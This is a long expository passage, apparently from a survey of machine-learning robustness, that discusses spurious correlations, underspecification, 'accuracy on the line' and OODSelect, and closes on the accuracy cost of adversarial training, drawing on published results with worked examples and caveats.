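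Other changes to training make a larger difference. In *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (2022), randomly altering the training images raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 80.7%, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to about 93.5%. The baseline figures match those Sagawa and her team published earlier, so other differences in training may explain part of the gain. Minimax training, which uses the group labels, reaches about 91% on the worst group.

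*Agree to Disagree* (2022) attributes the overuse of backgrounds in Waterbirds to simplicity bias. Another explanation is group size, since the network has only 56 pictures of waterbirds on land to learn from.

### Why errors on small groups cost so little

Average loss, like average accuracy, weights each group by its size, so misclassifying all 56 waterbirds on land adds only 1.2 points to the training error. If every error adds the same amount to the loss, a change that corrected 57 landbirds on land and misclassified all 56 waterbirds on land would lower the average loss. Accuracy would rise by 1.6 points for landbirds on land and drop from 100% to zero for waterbirds on land.

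A model that can't fit every training example can be accurate on average and still get most of a small group wrong. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues added a strong penalty on large weights, which stopped the network from fitting the training data perfectly. It classified 97.6% of the training images correctly, but only 20 of the 56 waterbirds on land (35.7%), its worst group. On the test set, it scored 95.7% on average and 21.3% on the worst group. When they instead stopped training after one pass through the data, the network scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group in the test set, close to the results of a classifier that looks only at the background.

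Without these restrictions, the network fitted all 56 training images, yet its worst-group accuracy on new images was still only 60%. A large network can fit a few images by memorising incidental details that don't help it classify new ones. As a rule of thumb, the team assumes that the difference between training loss and test loss is proportional to 1/√n for a group of n examples. By this rule, the difference for waterbirds on land would be almost eight times as large as for landbirds on land.

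Larger models can memorise more, which might make the problem worse. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, tested this on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair and the rare group is blond men. Standard training did badly on the worst group at every model size, so they gave each group equal total weight in the loss. Larger models then did better on average but worse on the worst group:

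| Worst-group accuracy | Best small model | Large models that fit all the training data |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 74.4% | falls below 40% |
| Waterbirds | 73.4% | 57.6% at best |

Suppose the training set has 1,000 photographs of cows and camels, 950 with the animal's usual background and 50 without. If the two groups have equal weight, classifying by background is right only half the time, while classifying by shape is right 85% of the time. A small model that can't memorise individual photographs therefore does best by using shape.

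A large model can reach zero loss using either the background or the shape, by memorising the photographs that the feature misclassifies. Equal weighting no longer matters, because zero loss is still zero after any reweighting. Memorising more photographs takes larger model weights, and training favours small ones. Training therefore favours the background, which leaves 50 photographs to memorise, over shape, which leaves about 150.

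If this account is right, deleting most of the common cases should help. With 50 photographs of each kind, a model that relies on the background has 50 left to memorise, while one that relies on shape has only 15. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues cut every group in CelebA to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the data. A large model then reached 84.9% on the worst group, about ten points more than the best small model trained on all the data, and was as accurate on average. In simulations, increasing model size no longer reduced accuracy on the worst group when the groups were equal in size, or when the spurious feature was noisy enough compared with the reliable one.

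The result therefore depends on the data and doesn't show that large models are less robust in general. The paper cites studies in which larger models were more robust to other kinds of shift.

### Equally accurate models that behave differently

Training the same model twice on the same data often produces different weaknesses, so a spurious feature or a small group is not always to blame. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that are equally accurate on fresh data from the training source. Those models may behave very differently on data from other sources.

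A simple model of an epidemic shows how equally good fits to the same data can give different forecasts. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how many people each infected person infects per day and D is how many days they stay infectious. Early data are enough to estimate only this difference, not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.45 with D = 4 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so they fit the first weeks equally well. But in the first case each person infects three others at the start, and about 30% of the population is ill at the peak. In the second, each infects 1.8 others and the peak is about 12%. The forecast depends on the values the fitting program happened to start from.

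The clearest demonstration in language models comes from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019). The researchers trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies learned from the same dataset, MNLI, and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. The researchers then tested each copy on new MNLI examples and on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words.

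| Test | Example | Lowest copy | Mean | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor" | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| HANS, extra phrase | "The tourist by the manager saw the artists" does not imply "The artists saw the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| HANS, passive | "The student was stopped by the doctor" does not imply "The student stopped the doctor" | 0% | 1% | 4% |

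Guessing would score 50% on HANS. The 100 copies scored within 1.2 points of each other on MNLI, but they differed by up to 72 points on the sentences with an extra phrase. All of them failed on passives. Retraining can help diagnose a failure. If every copy fails, as on passives, the data or the original model probably pushes training towards the shortcut. If only some fail, the training data didn't determine whether a copy would learn the shortcut, and retraining may produce a better copy without lowering average accuracy.

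The choice of training software can matter too. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) trained the same size of BERT with two programs. Both versions scored about 84% on MNLI, but one averaged 54% on HANS and the other 69%.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in several other fields. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made in training. Accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation between copies of 0.1 points. When the test photographs were heavily pixelated, accuracy averaged 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. Both tests used the same photographs, so the larger standard deviation can't be due to a smaller test set.

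A larger network, first trained on 300 million images, was more accurate on both tests, at 86.2% and 55.5%. Its copies varied less on pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, but more on low-contrast images, at 1.9 points compared with 0.8 for ResNet-50. More data and a larger model therefore improved accuracy without removing the differences between copies.

The medical evidence is weaker. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more in accuracy on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test set. There were only 287 such images, against 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test suggested that sampling error alone was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). Ten copies of a skin-condition model also varied in accuracy within particular skin types, but chance could explain most of the extra variation, except perhaps for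 one skin type (p = 0.03).

Ordinary test accuracy doesn't help much in finding the better copies. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the HANS experiment with 100 copies of a larger BERT and found a rank correlation of only 0.07 between accuracy on MNLI and accuracy on HANS. For 1,000 genetic risk scores developed mainly on British people, the correlation between performance on British and non-British people was 0.135. These scores were simple linear models, so underspecification isn't limited to neural networks.

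Whether fixing a weakness lowers average accuracy depends on its cause. In the two-feature example of cows and camels, making a model equally accurate on both backgrounds lowers its average accuracy by 10 points. With underspecification, robust and fragile models are equally accurate on average, so a developer can train several and keep the one that does best on a test of the relevant condition. The developer then needs to test the chosen model again on fresh cases.

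### Misleading features in vision-language models

In the experiments described so far, the last stage of training used labelled examples of a single task. Newer models that take both images and text learn from large, varied collections not tied to one task, which might weaken the influence of any single spurious feature. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for such features in 15 of these models.

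The team began with 11,225 multiple-choice questions about images that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out 194 errors that a misleading feature seemed to explain. For example, a person holding an umbrella in bright sunshine leads a model to answer that it is raining. For each question, the team generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 questions on which at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower when the feature was present.

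| Model | Original images | Generated images with the misleading feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models did worse than random guessing on the original images. The team had selected these questions because GPT-4o got them wrong, so its low score was expected, and other models often make the same mistakes. The generated images are a fairer test, though the team had also selected the questions partly by how badly models did on them. The 30- to 50-point drops from ordinary questions therefore show that misleading features can still cause large failures, but not how often they do. Only 1.7% of GPT-4o's errors passed both reviews. The true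 share could be higher, since GPT-4o did the first review itself and may have missed some. Newer models have since replaced those in the table and may do better.

Prompting GPT-4o to describe any misleading features and then answer without relying on them raised its accuracy from 16% to 42% on the original images and from 43% to 58% on the generated ones. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about two points.

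Further training helped more but also did more harm. The team trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on generated images with some of the misleading features. Its accuracy on misleading features left out of that training rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its overall performance fell by 14%. Yang, Lee and colleagues conclude that models rely on these shortcuts for some of their ordinary performance. This makes sense, because an umbrella is usually a sign of rain. However, the extra training used only cases where the obvious clue was wrong, so the model may also have learned to distrust good clues.

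### When the data can reveal a spurious feature

A developer has to know that a feature is spurious before removing it. One approach is to collect data from several environments, such as hospitals, and look for features whose relation to the label stays the same in all of them. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, worked out when this is possible.

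Whether training data can reveal which features are stable depends on how much the spurious features differ between environments. Suppose photographs of cows and camels come from two farms. If the background predicts the animal correctly 95% of the time at both farms, the data give no reason to trust it less than shape, and more photographs from the same farms won't help. If the background is right 95% of the time at one farm and 70% at the other, while shape is right 85% of the time at both, the data show that shape is the stable feature.

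Zhou and colleagues measure this difference with a separation γ. In the simplest case, it is the largest difference between any two environments in the average value of a spurious feature, among cases with the same reliable features. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the reliable features. Otherwise, in the linear model they analyse, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

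1 / (number of environments × γ²)

Halving the separation γ quadruples the data needed. The total across all environments depends on γ but not on the number of environments, so two very different hospitals can be more useful than ten similar ones. But every spurious feature has to vary between the environments, because one that never changes will look reliable.

Finding a reliable feature may take too long, even when the data are sufficient to identify it. One paper constructs problems in which trying every possibility would identify the reliable feature from a manageable amount of data, but no fast algorithm could. This result assumes that a related search problem is hard, which nobody has proved. Real datasets may be much easier than these constructed worst cases.

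When a training method fails to remove a spurious feature, the environments may be too similar. To check this, Zhou and colleagues suggest computing each feature's correlation with the label in every environment, subtracting the lowest correlation from the highest, and taking the median of these differences over all features. If the median is close to zero, data from a less similar site will probably help more than another training method.

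## Does higher accuracy bring robustness?

Two large comparisons of image classifiers, in 2020 and 2021, found that the models with the highest in-distribution accuracy (accuracy on fresh data from the training source) usually also had the highest out-of-distribution accuracy (accuracy on data from a different source). This is nearly the opposite of the cows and camels example, where the classifier that relied on the background was more accurate on average but less robust. Researchers still disagree about how far the result extends.

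### Accuracy on the line

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 models built for ImageNet. One of their tests used ImageNetV2, a second set of photographs that another team had collected by repeating the original procedure as closely as it could. The models did worse on the new photographs, but the ranking hardly changed. For the 78 models with standard training, a straight line on a rescaled graph predicted accuracy on the new set from accuracy on the old one with an R² of 1.00 after rounding. (R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for.)

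*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended this to several other shifts and more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. R² was 0.997 for a replication of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Researchers now call the pattern "accuracy on the line". Changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more data from the same source generally moved it along the line but not off it.

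The lines are straight only on a scale that stretches out the high accuracies. Miller and colleagues use the probit, which converts an accuracy into the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The step from 98% to 99% is as long on this scale as the step from 50% to 61%. The fitted line is then

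probit(out-of-distribution accuracy) = a × probit(in-distribution accuracy) + b

The slope a and the intercept b depend on the two data sources. In one of Miller and colleagues' simulations, the slope was 0.7 and the intercept about zero, which gives these readings:

| In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy on the line | Drop | Error rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72.2% | 7.8 points | 1.4 |
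| 90% | 81.5% | 8.5 points | 1.8 |
| 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 points | 2.5 |
| 99% | 94.8% | 4.2 points | 5.2 |

Every model on this line is less accurate on the new data than on the original data. An increase from 80% to 90% on the original data comes with a gain of 9.3 points on the new data, so the gap between the two grows by 0.7 points. A model with 99% accuracy on the original data makes five times as many errors on the new data. Models that are more accurate on the original data are therefore also more accurate on the new data, but their performance isn't necessarily more consistent across the two.

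Miller and colleagues also offer a simple theory of why a line appears. It treats each of two classes as a round cloud of points in a space with many dimensions, and a linear classifier as a flat boundary between the clouds. The probit of the classifier's accuracy is the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary, measured in units of the cloud's width. If the shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the width by γ, it multiplies every classifier's probit by α/γ, which is the slope of the line. The shift also pushes the centres in a random direction, but this has little effect because very little of the push is perpendicular to any one classifier's boundary. In the simulation, which had 100,000 dimensions, that share would typically be only about 0.3%.

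This explanation assumes that the direction of the push is unrelated to what the models learned. If the new data differ in exactly the features the models rely on, the push no longer cancels out, and models with the same in-distribution accuracy can differ widely in accuracy on the new data.

### Effective robustness

The line also gives a way to separate robustness from accuracy. Taori and colleagues define a model's effective robustness as its height above the line:

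effective robustness = out-of-distribution accuracy − accuracy that the line predicts

They illustrate the need for it with two hypothetical models. Model P scores 80% on the original test and 75% on the new one, while Model Q scores 90% and 76%. Based on the line in the table, a model with P's original accuracy should score 72.2% on the new test, so P's effective robustness is +2.8 points. Q should score 81.5%, so its effective robustness is −5.5 points. Yet Q is one point more accurate on the new data, so someone who cares only about that data should choose Q.

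Effective robustness is therefore more useful for judging training methods than for choosing a model. It can still mislead, because a method could raise a model above the line by lowering its accuracy on both tests. Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, the change in out-of-distribution accuracy that a method produces in a given model. On one test of neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist adversarial changes were on average 6.7 points above the line, but the training lowered their accuracy on that test by an average of 8.5 points. A useful method should score above zero on both measures.

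In 2020, few methods made models more robust than their ImageNet accuracy predicted. Training on much larger and more varied datasets was the main exception, but the benefit was small and inconsistent. One model that also learned from 300 million images in Google's collection lost 7.5 points when tested on ImageNetV2 instead of ImageNet, compared with a predicted loss of 8.6. Another model trained on the same collection did slightly worse than predicted. The remaining drop isn't simply due to harder photographs, since people are about equally accurate on both test sets.

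*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reached a similar conclusion about methods designed for unfamiliar data sources. It compared these methods on seven image datasets and found that standard training, done carefully, matched or beat them. Together, these results made a strong case for improving in-distribution accuracy and expecting out-of-distribution accuracy to follow.

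### When more accurate models do worse

Miller and colleagues had already found exceptions. The clearest was Camelyon17, the WILDS task of detecting tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Miller and colleagues found no linear relationship between the two accuracies, but they didn't report a negative one either.

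Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) re-examined the same slides in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten copies of a neural network that differed only in their random seed, and retrained the last layer of each for between one and ten passes through the data. In nearly every copy, accuracy rose slightly at the training hospitals and fell at the new one as training continued. They also trained thousands of last layers with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. These layers covered a much wider range of accuracies and showed the pattern more clearly. In some copies, accuracy rose at both the training hospitals and the new one up to a point, after which further gains at the training hospitals came with losses at the new one.

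When Teney and colleagues put all ten copies on one graph and kept only the models trained for ten passes, the downward trends disappeared. The remaining points formed a vertical band because the models had nearly equal in-distribution accuracy but very different out-of-distribution accuracy. They argue that earlier studies missed inverse patterns because of choices like these. Using many architectures doesn't solve the problem, since different architectures often learn similar things.

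Many developers also keep only the version of a model with the highest in-distribution accuracy, so they may discard a version that does better on out-of-distribution data without testing it there. On Waterbirds and on a collection of research papers from different years, the training pass with the best in-distribution accuracy often didn't have the best out-of-distribution accuracy. Teney and colleagues found that higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower out-of-distribution accuracy, to varying degrees, in four of five additional datasets.

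These experiments show that inverse patterns occur in real data, but not that they are common, and Teney and colleagues say their frequency is hard to estimate. The standard models also differed very little in in-distribution accuracy on the tissue slides. The trade-off is not a fixed limit of the task, because methods that build in extra knowledge about the slides have outperformed all of these models at both the old and the new hospitals.

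### Accuracy on the wrong line

Wrong labels can turn the line downward. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks to recognise 30 kinds of site in satellite images. They built the training set so that a site's region of the world helped to predict its type, and added label noise, meaning random errors in the labels, with a probability of one half. Their results depended on the noise and on whether the networks had fitted every training label, including the wrong ones:

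| Training labels | Fitted every label? | In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Rise together |
| Noisy | Yes | Move in opposite directions |
| Noisy | No | Rise together, but less closely |

The networks in the last row had stopped training early, were smaller, or had a stronger penalty on large weights. In a second experiment, on handwritten digits whose colour partly predicted the label, the relation was again positive with little label noise and negative with a lot.

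A model can't use reliable features to fit a wrong label. If someone has labelled a photograph of a cow as a camel, the animal's shape still indicates a cow, so the model has to memorise the photograph by its incidental details to fit the label. Sanyal and colleagues use the term "nuisance features" for features unrelated to the task. Giving weight to any one of them does little harm on familiar data, but many of them may change at once on new data.

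For linear classifiers, they prove that three conditions together are enough to cause errors on shifted data:

1. The model puts a weight of at least τ, and at most M, on each of k nuisance features.
2. On average, the shift pushes these features against the model's weights, by at least γ per unit of weight.
3. The model's margins are small. The largest margin, C, is no more than kτγ.

Let σ describe how much the shift in each feature varies from case to case. The probability that the shift reverses a correct prediction is then at least

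1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

The proof covers examples of one class, but the same argument works for the other. Suppose that every nuisance weight is 0.1, the shift averages 0.5 against each weight, σ is 1, and the largest margin is 1. With 20 nuisance features, the lower bound on the error rate is zero. With 40, it is 71%, and with 100 it is above 99.9%. Each weight stays the same, but with enough features their combined effect exceeds the margin.

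More data can make a model less robust when some labels are wrong. At a fixed rate of label noise, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels, and the model needs more nuisance features to fit them. In simulations with one useful feature out of 300, larger noisy datasets raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy. With clean labels, larger datasets raised both.

The second condition matters most because it describes a shift that opposes the model's weights, whereas Miller and colleagues' theory assumes a shift whose direction is unrelated to them. When Sanyal and colleagues varied the shift's direction in their simulations, the inverse relation was strongest when the shift directly opposed the weights and faded as the two became unrelated. The two theories are therefore compatible, but it is still unclear which kind of shift is more common in practice. The satellite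 experiment also used an error probability of one half, far above what most developers would accept, so its result shows what can happen but may not be typical.

### Looking inside the average with OODSelect

Even when out-of-distribution accuracy clearly rises with in-distribution accuracy, better models can do worse on most of the new examples, because out-of-distribution accuracy is an average. Suppose Model P has higher in-distribution accuracy than Model Q. On 77% of the new images, P scores 70% and Q scores 72%. On the other 23%, P scores 90% and Q scores 70%. P is ahead overall, by 74.6% to 71.5%, despite its lower accuracy on the larger group.

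Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, designed a method called OODSelect to find such images. Slice Finder and Domino look for groups on which one model does badly, but OODSelect looks for images on which the models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse than the others. It works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data. Measure each one's in-distribution accuracy, and record whether it is right or wrong on every out-of-distribution example.
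2. Divide the models at random, with 60% for the search, 20% for tuning it and 20% for the final test.
3. Choose a subset size S, and give each out-of-distribution example a weight between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the weights in small steps to make the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the weighted examples as low as possible. A penalty keeps the sum of the weights close to S.
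5. Use the tuning models to pick the best version of the search, and report the correlation among the test models, which played no part in the selection.
6. Repeat for other values of S to find the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation, which the team defines as −0.3 or lower.

With s_j as the weight of example j, step 4 minimises

correlation(in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ(S − Σs_j)²

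where λ sets the strength of the penalty. As in the work on accuracy on the line, the method converts accuracies to probits before computing the correlation.

The strongest result came from chest X-rays. The team trained 1,800 models on four collections to tell whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth collection. Across all the images, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 images, it was −0.60. The paper's full list of results gives −0.46 for a subset of the same size, so the correlation is negative but its exact strength is uncertain. On a subset of 30,000 images, the correlation was −0.99.

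Results for other datasets vary widely. The next table gives both the ordinary correlation and the rank correlation. A few extreme models can't dominate the rank correlation because it depends only on the order of the models.

| Test data | Correlation, all examples | Largest subset at −0.3 or lower | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
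| Online comments, toxic or not | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour slides, one hospital | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Tumour slides, another hospital | 0.99 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Photographs of objects (VLCS) | 0.95 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 0.81 | 6% | −0.30 | +0.35 |

The PACS result is weak. The subset has only 250 of the 3,929 sketches, its correlation has a standard error of 0.17, and its rank correlation is positive. A few unusual models may therefore account for the negative correlation. The same caution applies to the first tumour hospital, although its subset is much larger. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write that using rank correlation does not change their conclusions, which is true for the chest X-rays but not for these two datasets.

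Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the accuracy loss. It can be close to −1 even when the best models trail the worst by only half a point on the subset, as long as the trend is consistent. To judge the harm, a developer would also need to know how many points the better models lose there.

### Would a search always find such a subset?

The negative correlation also appeared in separate test models that the search had not used, which suggests that it didn't come only from accidents in the models used for selection. This partly answers the objection that anyone who searches 71,433 images for a bad subset will find one. The team also repeated the X-ray search with different architecture families for selection and testing. The correlation became weaker but stayed negative.

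Two control groups address other versions of the objection. Random subsets of X-rays gave a correlation of about 0.84 at the larger sizes, so taking fewer images doesn't alone reverse the trend. Small subsets of the images that models most often got wrong gave a correlation near zero, because almost every model failed on all of them. At 7,500 images, the correlation for these difficult X-rays reached −0.44, compared with −0.98 for OODSelect's subset of the same size. Difficulty may therefore explain some of the effect but not most of it.

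The search can also fail. No subset could show a real downward trend if a more accurate model were at least as likely as a less accurate one to classify each image correctly. On PACS, the correlation was already about zero for a subset of 750 sketches.

However, the test used new models, not new images. OODSelect picks images by how models perform on them, so a developer can't use it to tell whether the next patient's X-ray belongs to the bad subset. That would require knowing what the selected images have in common, and there is little evidence on this. Of the 55,000 selected X-rays, 68% had a label for certain conditions of the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% of all the images. This difference is statistically significant but too small to define the subset. For other datasets, the team asked AI models to describe what was distinctive about the selected images, but the answers were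 inconsistent.

A negative correlation also doesn't prove that a spurious feature is responsible. Wrong labels in the test set could produce one too, since a more accurate model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong. However, models that handle both images and text, used without any training on these tasks, showed positive correlations on the selected subsets, from 0.62 to 1.00. This counts against the label explanation, because wrong labels should have penalised the more accurate of these models as well. The result doesn't show that such models are robust, because they may have seen the test images before, or both test sets may be equally unfamiliar to them.

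Even when the line slopes upward, better models may do worse on large groups of cases. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write in their NeurIPS abstract that the upward correlation "can be" a result of averaging. In another version, they write that it "often" is, which is harder to support with seven test sets, two of them doubtful.

### Do the benchmarks test the right thing?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025, also presented at ICLR 2026) that a benchmark can reveal reliance on a spurious feature only if the feature becomes misleading enough in the new data. They derive the conditions for this and show that accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they checked still show accuracy on the line, so they conclude that these benchmarks are unsuitable for testing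 robustness to spurious features.

In the cows and camels example, the background classifier is more accurate than the shape classifier as long as more than 85% of the animals stand on their usual background. On a benchmark where 90% do, the classifier with higher in-distribution accuracy would therefore also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. The background classifier's weakness would show only on a benchmark where fewer than 85% do.

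To build better tests, the paper suggests looking for natural events that change such relations, such as a pandemic. Salaudeen says in *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, a Stanford HAI article about this work, that researchers tend to assume standard training on very large datasets is enough, but that some critical uses need more robustness.

Whether a benchmark is misspecified depends on what it is meant to measure. A benchmark of real shifts is valuable to a developer who wants to know how a model will do at a typical new site, because nobody chose the shifts to be hard. If most new sites resemble the training data, a model that relies on the background will usually do well, and the line correctly reflects this. The benchmark is much less useful to a developer who has to guarantee a minimum accuracy at every site, because a rare shift could still cause a serious failure.

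### Robustness on one test and on another

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model above the line on one new dataset also does better than predicted on others. They took language models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, and trained each further on a small number of examples from either MNLI, the sentence-implication dataset from the BERT experiments, or SNLI, a similar dataset. During training they repeatedly measured each model's accuracy on that dataset and on seven others.

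A model that is improving at the task tends to improve on every test. To remove this common cause, they fitted a curve for each of the other datasets that predicts accuracy on that dataset from in-distribution accuracy. They then calculated how far above or below the curve the model was at each point in training. This difference is close to effective robustness, measured over the training of one model. They checked whether the differences rose and fell together across datasets.

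The study found no general pattern in how accuracy on one dataset related to accuracy on another. The relationship between the same two datasets could be positive for one model and negative for another, and agreement was no stronger in larger models. The largest OPT model, trained on SNLI, scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs with similar wording, where guessing would score 50%. The study covers one task and fairly small, older models, so newer systems may behave differently. But Taori and colleagues had found much the same for images. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to artificial corruptions such as blur and noise, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial changes.

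### What both sides can agree on

Both sides can accept that in-distribution accuracy is a useful guide when models differ greatly in accuracy and the new data resemble the old. On the line with a slope of 0.7, a model with 95% accuracy beats one with 80% by about 15 points on the new data. Relying on a spurious feature would have to lower the first model's accuracy a lot to reverse that lead.

The findings can also be consistent because the line describes a particular set of models and a particular pair of datasets. Miller and colleagues found no line on the tumour slides, while Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found correlations of 0.80 and 0.99 on slides from two hospitals. The choice of models probably explains part of this difference, since including some very poor models can produce a high correlation even if the good ones follow no trend. A buyer choosing only among good models can't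 rely on such a correlation.

In that situation, a small local test is more useful than another decimal place of in-distribution accuracy. The tumour models with 95% accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital. If the hospital tested each model on 400 independent images of its own, the standard error of each accuracy estimate would be at most 2.5 points, small enough to tell the best models from the worst.

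## When resistance to adversarial changes costs accuracy

An adversarial change is one that someone designs to make a model fail, unlike an incidental change such as a different scanner at a new hospital. Training an image classifier to resist adversarial changes usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about whether this loss is unavoidable or comes from too little data and imperfect training methods.

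An adversarial change has to stay within a size limit, because a large enough change could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. The most common rule lets each colour value in an image change by at most ε. Colour values usually have 256 levels, so a limit of 8/255 allows a change of 8 levels, which people barely notice. Another rule limits the total change, computed as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

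Adversarial accuracy is the share of test cases that a model gets right under every permitted change. It can't exceed clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered inputs), because leaving the input unaltered is permitted. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes that computing adversarial accuracy exactly is generally intractable for a neural network. Testers therefore search for changes that cause errors. The search can miss some of these changes, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one.

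Adversarial training is the main method of raising adversarial accuracy. Instead of the average loss on the original training examples, it minimises

the average, over examples (x, y), of the largest loss on x + δ within the size limit

where δ is the change. At each step, the program looks for the change that most increases the loss on each example, then adjusts the model to reduce the loss on the altered version. This is minimax training within each example, but the method still averages over examples, so a small group counts for as little as it does in standard training.

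Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained the same network, ResNet-18, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 with different size limits:

| Limit in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under changes up to 2/255 | Accuracy under changes up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 95.1% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 76.8% | 20.5% |
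| 2/255 | 91.1% | 79.3% | 28.7% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 78.6% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 75.8% | 43.1% |

Training with adversarial changes limited to 1/255 lowers clean accuracy by only 2 points and raises accuracy under changes of up to 2/255 by 68 points. Increasing the limit from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by more than 4 points and raises accuracy under the largest changes by only 6.5 points.

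Whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often someone alters the inputs. If every error counts equally and alterations can be up to 8/255, the last model in the table makes fewer errors than the first only when someone alters more than about 20% of the images. If alterations can only be up to 2/255, the model trained at 1/255 makes fewer errors than the standard model even when someone alters just 3% of the images. An attacker may pick the images where an error does the most harm, and then robustness could be worth the lost accuracy even if the attacker alters a much smaller share.

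### One strong feature and many weak ones

The best-known argument that the cost can be unavoidable comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They describe an artificial task with two equally common labels, +1 and −1, and two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise.
- Each of d weak features equals the label times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

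With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the noise mostly cancels out in the average of all 10,000 features, which is centered 0.03 from zero on the correct side and has a standard deviation of only 0.01. The average has the correct sign 99.87% of the time, so a classifier can be almost perfect by using the weak features alone.

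Now suppose an adversary can change each feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. If the adversary moves every weak feature that far against the label, the average of the weak features points to the wrong class 99.87% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that this limits every possible classifier. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ (where δ is now the clean error rate), then for any size limit of 2η or more

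adversarial accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

For p = 0.95, the right-hand side is 19δ. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% adversarial accuracy. That limit falls to 19% at 99% clean accuracy and to 1.9% at 99.9%.

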